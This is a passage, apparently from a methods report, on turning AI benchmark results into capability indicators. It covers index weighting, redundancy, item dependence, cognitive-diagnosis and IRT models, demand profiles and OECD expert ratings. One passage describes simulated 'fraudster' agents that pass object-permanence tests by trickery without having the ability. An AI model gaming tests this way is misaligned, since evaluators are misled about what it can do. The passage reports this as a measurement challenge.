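The builder could instead keep T and change the weights to about 0.27 for reasoning, 0.40 for vision and 0.33 for the task, which makes the index 0.5A + 0.5B + 0.33U. Replacing T with U and adding a third of U to the average of A and B gives the same index, so the two repairs differ only in presentation.

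The choice can change a ranking. For example, a strong reasoner might score 80 for reasoning, 40 for vision and 58 on the task, while a system with strong vision scores 40, 80 and 52. The formula predicts task scores of 68 and 52, so the strong reasoner scored ten points lower than predicted and the other system scored exactly as predicted.

| Method | Strong reasoner | System with strong vision |
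|---|---|---|
| Average all three scores | 59.3 | 57.3 |
| Drop the task | 60 | 60 |
| Change the weights | 56.7 | 60 |
| Replace the task with its unpredicted part | 56.7 | 60 |

The plain average may still be appropriate. The strong reasoner did better on the task, so a buyer who needs that task done should prefer it. The last two methods lower its score because it did worse on the task than expected from its reasoning score, and that shortfall matters more to someone studying integration.

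U is also awkward to publish. A value of −10 means that a system scored ten points lower than others with the same reasoning and vision scores usually do, so the figure can change when the builder adds new systems to the comparison. It also includes measurement errors from all three tests. A weak system that scores 20, 20 and 30 gets +10, which readers could easily mistake for a good result. U is more useful as a diagnostic than as part of a headline figure.

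### Nominal weights and actual influence

Overlap can distort an index even when no test contains another. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011) describes a hypothetical university dean who rates staff by averaging their scores for publications, teaching and administration, and wants the three to count equally. If the scores are uncorrelated and publication scores have a variance of 7, compared with 1 for the others, publications account for 78 per cent of the variation in the overall rating. Teaching and administration account for less than 2 per cent each. Staff hardly differ on these two scores, so they have little effect on who comes top.

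The dean can fix this by rescaling the scores to have the same spread. Suppose she does this, and teaching and administration correlate at 0.7 while publications are unrelated to either. The squared correlation with the overall rating is now 0.23 for publications and 0.66 for teaching. A researcher could complain that teaching counts almost three times as much as publications.

The complaint is only partly fair, because some of teaching's apparent influence comes from administration. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) separates the two by predicting each component from the others and measuring how much of the variation in the index the unpredicted part explains. For the dean's ratings, that share is 0.12 for teaching and still 0.23 for publications. So teaching is the better guide to a person's overall rating, but publications contribute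 more that the other scores don't already cover. A builder who says an ability "counts for a third" should specify whether that refers to how well the ability predicts the index or to how much it contributes beyond the other scores.

Changing the weights doesn't always give each component its intended influence. Paruolo and colleagues examined six published indices, including the United Nations' Human Development Index and two university rankings, and found that nominal weights hardly ever matched actual influence. In most cases, because of the correlations between components, no set of non-negative weights could produce the intended influence. Becker and colleagues use a computer search to find the weights that come closest. If even those weights are far off, the builder has to change the components.

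AI leaderboards have the same problem. *BenchScope* (Sha and Zhao, 2026) studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which averaged six benchmark scores for each of 4,576 models. Two of the benchmarks, BBH and MMLU-Pro, ranked the models almost identically (correlation 0.96), so together they behaved almost like a single test with a third of the weight.

To measure redundancy across a whole set of tests, Sha and Zhao split the differences between models into uncorrelated patterns and calculate

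effective dimensionality = 1 / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …),

where each λ is the share of the variation that one pattern explains. The result is 1 if a single pattern explains everything, and 6 if six patterns explain equal shares. For the leaderboard it was 1.7, because the largest pattern explained about 76 per cent. Sha and Zhao treat the figure as a quick check for redundancy, not as a count of abilities.

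Weights can change which model ranks first even when tests agree so closely. When Sha and Zhao varied the weights at random, the top model changed in 38 per cent of cases. The model with the best equally weighted average ranked 441st on the leaderboard's mathematics test.

### Signs of one ability, or parts of an index

A correlation of 0.96 does not by itself establish double counting. According to the OECD handbook, when two equally weighted components measure the same thing, that thing gets twice the weight of a single component, but different measures of one subject almost always correlate to some degree. In an index of how ready firms were for electronic business, the share of firms using the internet correlated at 0.88 with the share that had a website. The handbook leaves open whether these are one aspect of adopting technology or two, and advises index builders to consider what each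 component means as well as the statistics.

What a component means depends on whether the tests are signs of something or parts of it. Bollen and Bauldry (2011), in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, trace much of the present awareness of this distinction to a 1991 paper by Bollen and Lennox. In a reflective scale, an underlying ability produces the test results:

score on test i = loadingᵢ × ability + errorᵢ.

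In a formative index, the index is made up of its components:

index = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ.

Bollen and Bauldry stress that the w's in such an index are weights that someone chose, not effects that someone discovered. (They call this kind of index a composite and reserve a separate category for components that cause an underlying state without fully determining it, as divorce and moving house may cause stress.)

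*On the (Mis)Use of Composite Indices* (Millimet and Paloyo, 2026) illustrates the difference with financial literacy and household wealth. A survey of questions about money is reflective because a person's financial literacy affects their answers. An index of household assets is formative because the assets make up the household's wealth. Adding another good question about interest rates to the survey gives a better estimate of financial literacy, but listing the family car twice in the asset index makes the family look richer than it is.

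In a reflective scale, correlation between tests is expected and useful. The scores correlate because they depend on the same ability, and averaging them reduces the influence of each test's separate errors. Counting that ability more than once can't give it too much weight, because the scale measures nothing else. The components of a formative index need not correlate, and any overlap between them gives extra weight to what they share.

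Removing a test also affects the two structures differently. Kruasom (2026) explains in *Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* that dropping one of several signs of an ability may make a scale less reliable but leaves its meaning largely intact, whereas dropping a component can change what an index measures. A reading scale with four good tests would still measure reading without one of them, but an index of household robots that lost its only grasping test would measure something different.

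The same pair of tests can thus be harmless in one indicator and distorting in another. If the leaderboard's average estimates one general ability, BBH and MMLU-Pro both measure it, and their agreement is reassuring, but if the average is meant to cover six different abilities, the pair gets too much weight. The builder has to decide which claim to make, because correlations can't show which is right. Kruasom notes that shared wording or a shared method can also make tests correlate, and with AI systems, differences in size and release date can too.

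A test that correlates highly with others can still be worth keeping. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work*, a benchmark from 2026, has judges rate each piece of work on five criteria. Across 210 attempts, even the least related pair, factual accuracy and presentation, correlated at 0.45. The five criteria probably reflect only two or three underlying factors, yet each contributed something distinct to the decision to accept or reject the work. For example, invented figures can make a report unusable even if it is excellent in most respects.

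Most capability indicators need both structures. Several reading tests may reflect one reading ability, while the overall index is made up of reading, vision and other parts. If a builder averages three reading tests and one vision test, reading gets three quarters of the weight only because it has more tests. Averaging the reading tests first, and then averaging that result with the vision score, gives reading and vision equal weight.

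A complex task is harder to place in this arrangement because it is a poor sign of any one ability. It could still be a separate part of the index, representing useful work done. The builder then has to either accept that the task counts vision and other tested abilities again, or adjust the weights.

### Items that share their errors

Local dependence is the correlation between test items that remains after accounting for the ability they measure. It can arise when items share a passage, a starting state or an early mistake. Averaging the items doesn't remove the error they share, just as averaging two thermometers that both hang in direct sunlight doesn't correct for the sun.

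The size of the loss follows from the variance of an average. The average of k independent errors has 1/k of the variance of a single error. If every pair of errors correlates at r, that variance is 1 + (k − 1)r times as large. The k items therefore carry the information of

k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

independent items. Ten items at r = 0.5 count as 10 / 5.5, or about 1.8. Adding more items hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, uses the same correction, which survey statisticians call Kish's design effect.

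Losses of this kind occur in ordinary language benchmarks. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error, a measure of the score's uncertainty, of 0.44 points. Accounting for shared passages roughly tripled it to 1.34. Because information is inversely proportional to the square of the standard error, the 9,622 questions provided only about as much information as a thousand independent ones.

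Grouping doesn't always matter this much. The correction raised the standard error by only 10 per cent for RACE-H, another reading test with several questions per passage, but by 88 per cent for MGSM, a set of 250 mathematics problems in ten languages. Builders therefore have to measure the dependence. *evalci* (2026), a software library that calculates these corrected errors, was created in response to the habit of publishing evaluation results without error bars.

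The r in the formula should be the correlation between the items' errors, which is easy to confuse with the correlation between their scores. Suppose the scores on ten reading items correlate at 0.5 across a hundred models because models that are better at reading get most of the items right. That correlation comes from the ability the test is meant to measure. If the errors are independent, r is 0 and all ten items count in full. Setting r to 0.5 would penalize the items for measuring reading ability well and discard more than four fifths of the evidence.

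For the same reason, the strong correlations between benchmarks on Zhu's leaderboard are not values of r, and neither are the correlations in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026). *Harbor-Index* found that a few tasks from the programming benchmark HumanEvalFix could stand in for most of the others, whereas about 70 per cent of the tasks in the security benchmark CyberGym were independent. Tasks that can stand in for one another may be good measures of the same skill. They may also share errors, but one can tell only after removing the effect of the skill.

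A common check is Yen's Q3. The evaluator estimates each system's ability and each item's difficulty, uses these estimates to predict every result, and subtracts the prediction from the actual result. Q3 is the correlation between these differences for two items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) reports an average Q3 of 0.002 for GSM8K, a set of arithmetic problems, and 0.004 for HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to short texts. Only about 1 per cent of HellaSwag's item pairs had a Q3 above 0.20 after a standard adjustment.

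These averages are reassuring for short tests, but less so for long ones. If the true average correlation between items were 0.002, a test of 1,000 items would carry only about as much information as 333 independent items. An estimate that small could also be an artefact of the fitted model, so it doesn't prove that such a loss occurs.

Miller's correlations, unlike Q3, include differences in difficulty between passages. He compares one model's answers within and between passages, so differences in ability between models can't inflate the correlations. Including passage difficulty is appropriate for estimating how the model would do on new passages. Q3 removes item difficulty, so it is better suited to checking whether a fixed set of items measures only ability.

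Complex tasks are especially prone to local dependence because one attempt can produce many marks. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which presents a method for marking open-ended answers against lists of criteria, acknowledges that marks for the same answer may remain dependent after allowing for ability. If items aren't labelled by group, a builder can look for groups by comparing the items' wording, as *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does. That paper found that treating all prompts as independent overestimated how much evidence common benchmarks provide.

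Corrections for grouping also need enough groups. *GYROval* cites a conventional minimum of about 50, below which the corrected standard errors tend to be too small. An indicator with twelve tasks, each split into twenty items, has 240 marks but only twelve groups, so adding tasks would help it much more than adding marks per task.

False precision can then distort the weights. The OECD handbook notes that indicator builders sometimes give more weight to statistically reliable data. If they judge reliability by the number of items, a task split into 200 checkpoints will outweigh one split into 20, even though each task may have been attempted only once. Pooling all the items and reporting the share passed has the same effect.

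### Overlap as deliberate weighting

A defender of the original index could reply that reasoning ought to count more than vision because more work depends on it. On this view, the effective weight of 0.57 isn't an error, and removing the overlap would hide something true about the abilities that work requires. The OECD handbook allows for this position. It describes all weights as value judgements and says that builders can either correct for correlations or keep them as features of what they are measuring.

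The reply is sound if the index is meant to measure useful work and the tasks are a fair sample of that work. If a builder samples tasks in proportion to the time people spend on them, and many of those tasks require reasoning, the extra weight on reasoning reflects real demand for it. If the builder instead uses whatever tasks already have benchmarks, the weight reflects what benchmark designers found interesting or easy to mark.

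The effective weight should also stay at the value the builder chose. If A, B and one task that behaves like 0.7A + 0.3B are weighted equally, reasoning has an effective weight of 1.7 / 3, or 0.57. With ten such tasks, its weight rises to (1 + 7) / 12, or 0.67. Someone who thought 0.57 was right has no reason to accept 0.67 just because nine more benchmarks have come out. A deliberate weight is one that the builder announces, checks against the effective weight, and restores when the set of tests changes. The simplest way to do this is to measure reasoning and vision separately and publish the weights, so that readers can dispute them.

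Giving an ability more weight because every task needs it has a more serious problem. The handbook explains that the weights in an average determine how much of one score makes up for a shortfall in another, so an index of this kind is compensatory. But if every task needs reasoning, no amount of vision can make up for a lack of reasoning. The formula would give 43 points to a system that scored 100 for vision and 0 for reasoning, although that system could not finish a single task.

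## Statistical models that link task results to capabilities

Averaging scores can reward a system that lacks an essential ability. Researchers can avoid this by predicting successes and failures instead. They list how much of each capability every test item or task requires (its demand profile), then look for the capability levels that best explain all of the system's results.

*Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated arena where an agent has to reach a reward hidden behind one of three walls. The agent must understand that the reward still exists when it is out of sight (object permanence), remember which wall it is behind, and navigate over ramps to reach it. If the agent fails, it could lack any of these three abilities. But if it does well on other tasks that require difficult navigation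 or a good memory, it probably failed because it lacks object permanence.

To do this with many results at once, let θ stand for a system's capabilities and y₁, …, yₙ for its results. If the results are independent once the capabilities are known, then

P(y₁, …, yₙ | θ) = P(y₁ | θ) × P(y₂ | θ) × … × P(yₙ | θ).

Each result appears in this product once, even if it depends on several capabilities. A failed attempt to fetch a mug can therefore lower the estimates for both recognition and grasping without being counted twice.

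### Skills that a system has or lacks

Cognitive diagnosis models, which psychologists developed to find out which skills a pupil has yet to learn, use the simplest demand profiles. Their starting point is a Q-matrix, a table with a row for each test and a column for each skill. For a simplified fetching robot, it might look like this:

| Test | Recognition | Grasping |
|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 1 | 0 |
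| Pick up an object from a known spot | 0 | 1 |
| Fetch a named object | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a robot with every skill that a test requires passes it 90 per cent of the time, and a robot that lacks any of them passes 20 per cent of the time by luck. Before testing, all four combinations of having or lacking two skills are equally likely. The robot then names an object correctly, which raises the probability that it can recognise objects from 50 to 82 per cent. When it next fails to fetch an object, the calculation compares how likely both results are under each combination.

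| Recognition | Grasping | Chance of these two results | Probability of this combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 8% |
| Yes | No | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 64% |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 14% |
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 | 14% |

The probability that the robot can recognise objects is now 72 per cent, and the probability that it can grasp them is 22 per cent. The failure counts mostly against grasping, because the robot has already passed a recognition test. If the evaluator had treated the failed fetch as a separate test of each skill, it would have counted in full against both, and the probabilities would have been 36 per cent for recognition and 11 per cent for grasping.

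The Q-matrix also gives a precise reason to keep isolated-capability tests. A robot that can't recognise objects, one that can't grasp them and one that can do neither all have a 20 per cent chance of fetching the object. Repeating the fetching task, however many times, can't distinguish these robots. In a model of this kind, an evaluator who wants to distinguish every combination of skills needs at least one test for each skill that requires only that skill.

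### Capabilities that come in degrees

A robot may recognise mugs on an empty table but not on a cluttered one, so "has" and "lacks" are often too crude. Item response theory, a statistical method that many school examinations use, puts ability and difficulty on one scale. The chance of success depends on the margin m, which is the ability minus the difficulty:

P(success) = σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵐ).

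A margin of 0 gives a 50 per cent chance, a margin of +1 gives 73 per cent and a margin of −1 gives 27 per cent.

Multidimensional item response theory models the probability of success on a task as a function of several abilities. Its usual form is compensatory, meaning that strength in one ability can offset weakness in another, because success depends on a weighted sum of the abilities. A non-compensatory model can instead multiply the separate probabilities of meeting each of the task's demands.

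Suppose a task requires recognition and grasping, and a robot is one unit below the demand for recognition but one unit above the demand for grasping. If the two count equally, the compensatory model gives

σ((−1 + 1) / 2) = σ(0) = 0.50,

while the non-compensatory product is

σ(−1) × σ(1) = 0.27 × 0.73 ≈ 0.20.

There are also intermediate rules. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, use a "soft minimum", in which the combined margin is

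−(1/τ) × ln(average of e^(−τm)).

When τ is close to 0, the result is roughly the ordinary average of the margins. As τ grows, the result approaches the lowest margin, so the weakest capability determines it.

| Rule | Margins −1 and +1 | Margins −1 and +3 | Margins 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average (compensatory) | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Soft minimum, τ = 1 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.50 |
| Weakest margin only | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.50 |
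| Product | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

Better grasping helps a lot under the average but hardly at all under the product, which cannot exceed the 0.27 that recognition allows. The product is also low partly because it falls with each capability added to the list. Under the product, a robot that exactly meets two demands has a 25 per cent chance of success, while one that exactly meets seven has less than 1 per cent. The difference between 0.50 and 0.20 in the first column therefore doesn't measure compensation alone.

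Some tasks fit one rule better than the other. Prunty and colleagues suggest that someone who often forgets to do things they intended to do can compensate with structured planning, but that excellent spatial reasoning won't help a person drive if they have never learned the movements.

Researchers who use item response theory usually estimate item properties and system abilities together, from the results of many systems. As Burden and colleagues point out, adding new systems can then change the estimates for old ones, which makes it harder to compare an indicator from year to year. Psychometricians can limit this drift by holding the values of a set of common items fixed. Item response theory also can't predict performance on a new item until some systems have tried it. The linear logistic test model, which Gerhard Fischer described in 1973, is an exception because it calculates an item's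 difficulty from features that a person can list in advance. Demand profiles build on the same idea.

### What a group of tasks shares

Complex tasks may have something in common that no list of capabilities includes. A bifactor model makes room for this by giving each test two sources of success, a general factor G that affects all the tests and a group factor S that affects only some of them:

P(success) = σ(aG + bS − d).

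Here a and b are the test's loadings on the two factors, and d is its difficulty. Researchers normally require the general factor G and the group factor S to be uncorrelated, so that S does not repeat information already in G.

In the earlier example of two question-and-answer tests and two complex tasks, each task had a loading of 0.8 on the general factor and 0.4 on a group factor that only the tasks shared. The general factor therefore explains 64 per cent of the variation in a task's scores (0.8²), the group factor explains 16 per cent (0.4²), and the remaining 20 per cent is specific to that task. An indicator could report the two factors as separate figures without counting any of this variation twice. But it would need more than two tasks, because the correlation between two tasks determines only the product of their group loadings, not each loading separately.

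Bifactor models can also account for local dependence between marks for the same attempt, because a group factor for each attempt captures whatever affected all of that attempt's marks.

### Measurement layouts

Burden and colleagues wanted to profile a single AI system from its own results, without data from other systems. Their measurement layouts are networks that connect the features of a task to a system's capabilities, biases and unexplained unreliability. The researcher chooses a formula for each connection, such as a product if the task requires two capabilities together or a sum if one can replace the other. A computer then estimates the range of capability levels that could plausibly have produced the results.

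The first test of this method used 68 agents from the Animal-AI Olympics, a competition in which agents look for rewards in a simulated arena. The layout described each of 69 tasks by the reward's size, its distance, how far it was to the left or right, and whether it was behind the agent. The layout included two capabilities, navigation and vision, and multiplied them because good navigation is useless to an agent that can't see the reward.

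With only 69 results per agent, the estimates were rough. One agent that succeeded in 54 per cent of tasks had an estimated navigation ability of 2.5 on a scale up to 5.3, with a standard deviation of about 1.1. For agents that succeeded in 20 to 70 per cent of tasks, the layouts still predicted results on unseen tasks better than the agents' average success rates did. The layouts did this without a separate set of tests for each capability.

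Nobody knew the true abilities of those agents, so the researchers ran a second experiment with two teams. One team invented 30 agents with known profiles and simulated their results on a test of object permanence. The other team had to work out the profiles from the results, and described about 75 per cent of the agents correctly. It was especially good at identifying a single specific weakness in agents that had object permanence.

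The second team did not recognise the "fraudsters", agents that lacked object permanence but used tricks such as going to where the reward was last visible. It also misjudged agents whose behaviour depended on something the layout left out. One invented agent had object permanence only in tasks with cups, and since the layout did not record the type of task, the team concluded that the agent lacked the ability. Accurate estimates therefore require the layout's designer to know which features of the task affect behaviour. For the 13 agents whose behaviour depended only on features in the layout, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.28 for all 30 agents.

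### Adding a term for integration

None of these models can identify an integration failure unless the researcher includes that possibility in the model. Suppose the robot in the Q-matrix example passes both of its separate tests and then fails to fetch the object. The probability that it has both skills falls from 67 to 20 per cent. The model allows only two explanations for the failure, a missing skill or bad luck, and a missing skill is the more likely of the two.

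The remedy is to add a term that applies only to complex tasks:

P(success) = σ(combined margin + γc).

Here c is 0 for an isolated-capability test and 1 for a complex task, and each system has its own value of γ. If γ is negative, the system does worse on complex tasks than its separate capabilities predict.

Suppose isolated tests show that a system is one unit above both demands of a task. The compensatory model predicts success in 73 per cent of attempts, but the system succeeds in only 50 per cent. Since 50 per cent corresponds to a combined margin of 0, γ must be −1. Complex-task results alone could not determine γ, because the 50 per cent would also fit capabilities that exactly met the demands with γ at 0, or capabilities two units above the demands with γ at −2.

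The same systems therefore have to take both kinds of test. If one group of systems took the isolated tests and another took the complex tasks, lower-than-expected scores on the tasks could mean either that the second group combined its capabilities badly or that its capabilities were weaker.

Prunty and colleagues found a closely related problem when they simulated 20 systems with known capabilities and tried to recover those capabilities from the results. When they gave each system its own constant term on every item, the estimates of overall capability correlated with the true values at only 0.12, because a high constant has the same effect as high capabilities. When all the systems shared one constant, the correlation was 0.98. Both versions recovered each system's relative strengths and weaknesses equally well (0.92). An integration term that applied to every item would act as a separate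 constant for each system. The isolated tests prevent this because c is 0 on them.

The size of γ also depends on how the model combines capabilities. For a system one unit above both demands, multiplying the two success probabilities gives a predicted success rate of 53 per cent (0.73 × 0.73) instead of 73 per cent. If the actual rate is 50 per cent, there is then almost no shortfall to attribute to integration. A researcher who reports an integration failure should check whether it still appears when the model combines capabilities differently.

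Even then, γ can include other difficulties that complex tasks share, such as their length. A demand profile can account for length by listing it as a separate demand, as one rating scheme does under the name "volume".

### Rating the demands of 16,108 questions

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) developed that scheme in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* to produce demand profiles for ordinary AI benchmarks. A revised version appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026). An earlier scheme by Tolan and colleagues, like a Q-matrix, had recorded only whether a task needed each capability. Zhou and colleagues wrote 18 rubrics that rate demands from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and verbal comprehension, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual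 an item is and its volume, which can also make it harder.

Volume rises with the logarithm of the time that a fully competent person would need. Ten simple additions that must all be right have a higher volume than one, but they demand the same level of quantitative reasoning. As a rule of thumb, about a tenth as many people should be able to reach each level of a rubric as the level below. The Sally–Anne test, which asks where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away, might be at level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

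OpenAI's GPT-4o applied the rubrics to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. The resulting profiles showed that tests meant to isolate one capability often required others too. A civil service examination meant to test logical reasoning, for instance, also required widely varying levels of knowledge of the applied and social sciences. None of the 20 benchmarks both covered a good range of what it was meant to measure and kept other demands low.

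The profiles also help explain results that look contradictory. One version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 90.5 per cent on GSM8K's school arithmetic problems but 13.3 per cent on the hard part of OlymMATH, although both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. Its estimated ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5, which is well above the level 2 that a typical GSM8K problem demands but close to the 4 or 5 that the hard OlymMATH problems often demand.

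To estimate one ability, Zhou and colleagues take the items that demand no other ability at a higher level, plot the success rate against the demand level, and find the level at which a system succeeds half the time. For Llama-3.1-405B's knowledge of natural science, they had 3,785 such items and estimated an ability of 4.3. Adding many copies of the hardest items to the test would lower the average score but not the estimated ability.

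This procedure estimates each ability separately. An item that demands level 4 in both logic and mathematics, and no higher level in any other ability, contributes to both curves, so two abilities in the published profile can rest partly on the same results. The forecasts avoid this problem because each result enters the calculation once. For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, to predict success from all the demands together, plus a measure of how easy the answer is to guess.

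The researchers judged the forecasts mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5. The random forest averaged 0.84 on items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on tasks it had never seen, and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A Llama model trained to forecast directly from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on unseen tasks (0.79), and its performance fell much further on new benchmarks. It also took about 300 hours on a graphics processor for each language model being forecast, compared with a few seconds for the random forest.

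Microsoft's blog post about the work, *ADeLe*, reports a higher accuracy, about 88 per cent, on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This figure appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC on familiar tasks, which was 0.882. Its AUROC on unseen tasks was 0.852, and AUROC does not measure the share of forecasts that were correct.

The forecasts carry over well to new questions, but all of them were text items with short answers that another language model could mark. These results do not show that demand profiles can predict whether an agent will finish a day's work with software tools.

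Other researchers have since reused the ratings. *Scales++* (2025) uses 16 of the dimensions to choose smaller sets of test items that cost less to run. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026), which studies AI systems' propensities, describes each prompt by its 18 demand levels.

### Six AI systems and 410 employees

In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues applied the approach to 18 capabilities that ordinary jobs draw on, such as planning, working memory and empathy. They wrote rubrics for these capabilities and had two language models rate about 19,500 benchmark items. They then used a measurement layout to estimate the capabilities of six AI systems from Google and OpenAI. The layout estimates the capabilities jointly and counts each result once, unlike the curves of Zhou and colleagues.

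Estimating the capabilities jointly gave a very different picture from average accuracy. The six systems got 59.0 per cent of items right when the item required semantic memory (knowledge of facts and meanings) and 56.8 per cent when it required instrumental reasoning, which includes working out causes and what one can do with an object. These accuracies are similar because nearly every item required both capabilities. The joint estimates, on a logarithmic scale, were 5.59 for semantic memory and 1.22 for instrumental reasoning. They take into account the pattern of failures as each demand rises, which the average accuracies do not show.

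That contrast needs some caution, because Prunty and colleagues do not assume that level 4 on one rubric is as hard as level 4 on another. It is therefore safer to compare two systems on one capability than two capabilities of one system. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, reached 4.25 for planning and simulating actions, while the next-best system reached 2.37. Differences between systems in knowledge and language were smaller.

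The researchers surveyed employees about what their work requires and kept 410 of 539 responses after quality checks. Each person picked the five of 18 work activities that mattered most in their job. For each activity, they imagined building a robot helper, chose the five capabilities it would need most, and divided 100 points among them. Planning, memory and language ranked near the top for almost every activity. Respondents gave social abilities more weight for activities that involved working with other people.

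The suitability of a system for an activity is a weighted geometric mean of its capabilities:

suitability = θ₁^w₁ × θ₂^w₂ × … × θₖ^wₖ,

where the weights w come from the points and add up to 1. By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable system for all 18 activities and Gemini 3 Flash came second. The other four were close together. A single overall score would have produced much the same ranking, so the detailed profiles were more useful for finding weak points than for choosing a system.

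A high weight for language also doesn't mean that a job requires a high level of it. Reading may be essential to a warehouse worker who never has to read anything harder than a label. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that their scores therefore can't give the probability that a system will do a job successfully, and they recommend using the scores to decide where to run a pilot. Predicting success would require rating the job's actual tasks with the same rubrics as the test items, then checking the predictions against how well systems do the work.

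### Who decides what a task demands

These models depend on the demand ratings, and a language model now supplies most of them. Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with those of five people, using an index on which 0 means no more agreement than random ratings would produce and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement among the five people averaged 0.83, and agreement between their consensus and GPT-4o was 0.86. Both figures are good, but the five raters helped write the paper and presumably understood the rubrics better than outsiders would.

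Agreement between raters was lower in the workplace study, which compared ratings by GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash. The two models' ratings had a correlation of at most 0.09 for two of the 18 capabilities (attention with inhibitory control, and remembering to do things later), and the researchers dropped both. Correlations for the other 16 ranged from 0.38 to 0.81. Where the correlation was near 0.38, the choice of rater could noticeably change a profile.

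Raters can also agree and still be wrong, because the rubrics describe what a task demands of a person, and an AI system may do the task another way. Prunty and colleagues give the example of programming, where people rely heavily on planning but AI systems often succeed by matching patterns. Demand ratings do predict results on unfamiliar tasks, which random or irrelevant ratings could not do. This is the best reply to the objection, but it shows only that a rating tracks something that makes items hard, not that the rubric labels it correctly.

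Complex tasks are harder to rate than questions. *Agent psychometrics* (2026), a study of programming agents, found that predicting a task's difficulty required more than the problem statement. The existing code, the tests and the correct solution all added information. A rater who sees only the instructions for a complex task will probably miss much of what it demands.

### Rival models that fit equally well

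Two models with different accounts of a system's capabilities may predict almost the same results. Bifactor models are a well-known example, since they often fit well even when a different structure produced the data. Rules for combining capabilities can also be hard to tell apart. Prunty and colleagues tried values of τ from 0, which is fully compensatory (strength in one capability can make up for weakness in another), to 2. In their simulations, the average correlation between true and estimated capabilities ranged only from 0.79 to 0.85. They chose τ = 1 because it gave the best result for the worst-estimated capability.

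This was a choice about what the test items could measure, not a finding about how AI systems work. The researchers used the same rule to simulate and analyse the results, so, as they note, the simulation could not have shown that the rule was wrong.

Evaluators can compare the rival models by choosing tasks on which their predictions differ. If a system is one unit below a task's demand for recognition and three units above its demand for grasping, it should succeed in 73 per cent of attempts under the compensatory model and 26 per cent under the product model. A few dozen attempts would usually show which prediction is closer. On tasks where the two margins are equal, a small adjustment for difficulty would make the models' predictions almost indistinguishable.

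### Demands that rise together

Methods that rely on differences between systems can't estimate many abilities from only a few systems. Measurement layouts largely avoid this problem because they learn about each system from its own results, and an AI system can answer thousands of questions. But more questions don't help if the demands on different abilities always rise together. For example, if questions that require more reasoning always require more knowledge too, a failure can't show which the system lacked.

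Prunty and colleagues found so much of this overlap that they merged their 16 remaining capabilities into eight. Some of the eight were still hard to measure. Every item required language, but 97 per cent required it only at level 1 or 2, so the items gave little information about the level at which a system's language ability would fail. The merged capability called "information integration and control" is also a demand that raters found in single items, and it does not measure whether a system can complete a whole task.

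Merging makes the estimates more stable but the profile coarser. The alternative is to add items with uneven demands, such as a difficult reasoning problem written in very simple language. Such items are effectively isolated-capability tests. Zhou and colleagues expect that "purer" items would improve their predictions on new benchmarks.

### Profiles of models and profiles of agents

Prunty and colleagues profiled language models without tools, whereas businesses increasingly use agents with memory, planning software and access to other programs. These additions can make up for a weakness in the model. A program that tracks things the model can no longer see substitutes for object permanence, and a clear list of available actions reduces the need to work out what is possible. A profile of the model alone may therefore understate the agent's capabilities.

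It could also be too optimistic, because the agent has to choose the right tool, use it correctly and interpret the result, which the bare model never had to do. Evaluators should therefore give the agent the same tools on both kinds of test, and repeat the tests whenever the tools change. If they profile the bare model but test the agent on the complex tasks, γ will combine the effect of the tools with the effect of integration, and a helpful tool could completely hide an integration failure.

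## How the OECD's five-level scales combine capabilities and tasks

Statistical models of capability need many test results, but for some abilities, such as helping a person to get dressed, there are hardly any AI tests. The OECD has therefore relied heavily on expert judgement. In 2022 it asked computer scientists to rate AI on whole work tasks, and then on the capabilities those tasks require. Neither exercise worked very well. In 2025 the OECD published nine scales of AI capability, using tasks to explain what each level means.

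### Whole tasks and their steps

Kalamova's *Assessing AI capabilities on occupational tests* describes the two 2022 studies. In July, 12 experts considered 13 tasks from German and American examinations that certify workers in six occupations, including nursing, cosmetology and metalworking. For each task, they answered the question "How confident are you that AI technology can carry out the task?" on a scale from 0 per cent ("No, AI cannot do it") to 100 per cent ("Yes, AI can do it") in steps of 25. They could consider any technique that researchers had demonstrated, even if nobody used it commercially. Only the final result mattered, so they could also imagine rearranging the materials to suit a machine.

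Average confidence ranged from 10 to 92 per cent. It was high for the dental assistants' tasks, which relied on retrieving information, and lower for tasks that required precise hand movements or advanced reasoning. At least seven of the 12 experts agreed that four tasks were feasible and five were not. Kalamova calls this full consensus, although it required only a simple majority.

The experts' average confidence across the tasks ranged from 30 per cent (Hernández-Orallo) to 73 per cent (Avrin), with the other ten experts between 40 and 60 per cent. In a panel of 12, replacing one expert like Hernández-Orallo with one like Avrin would raise the overall average by about 3.6 percentage points, even if AI had not changed.

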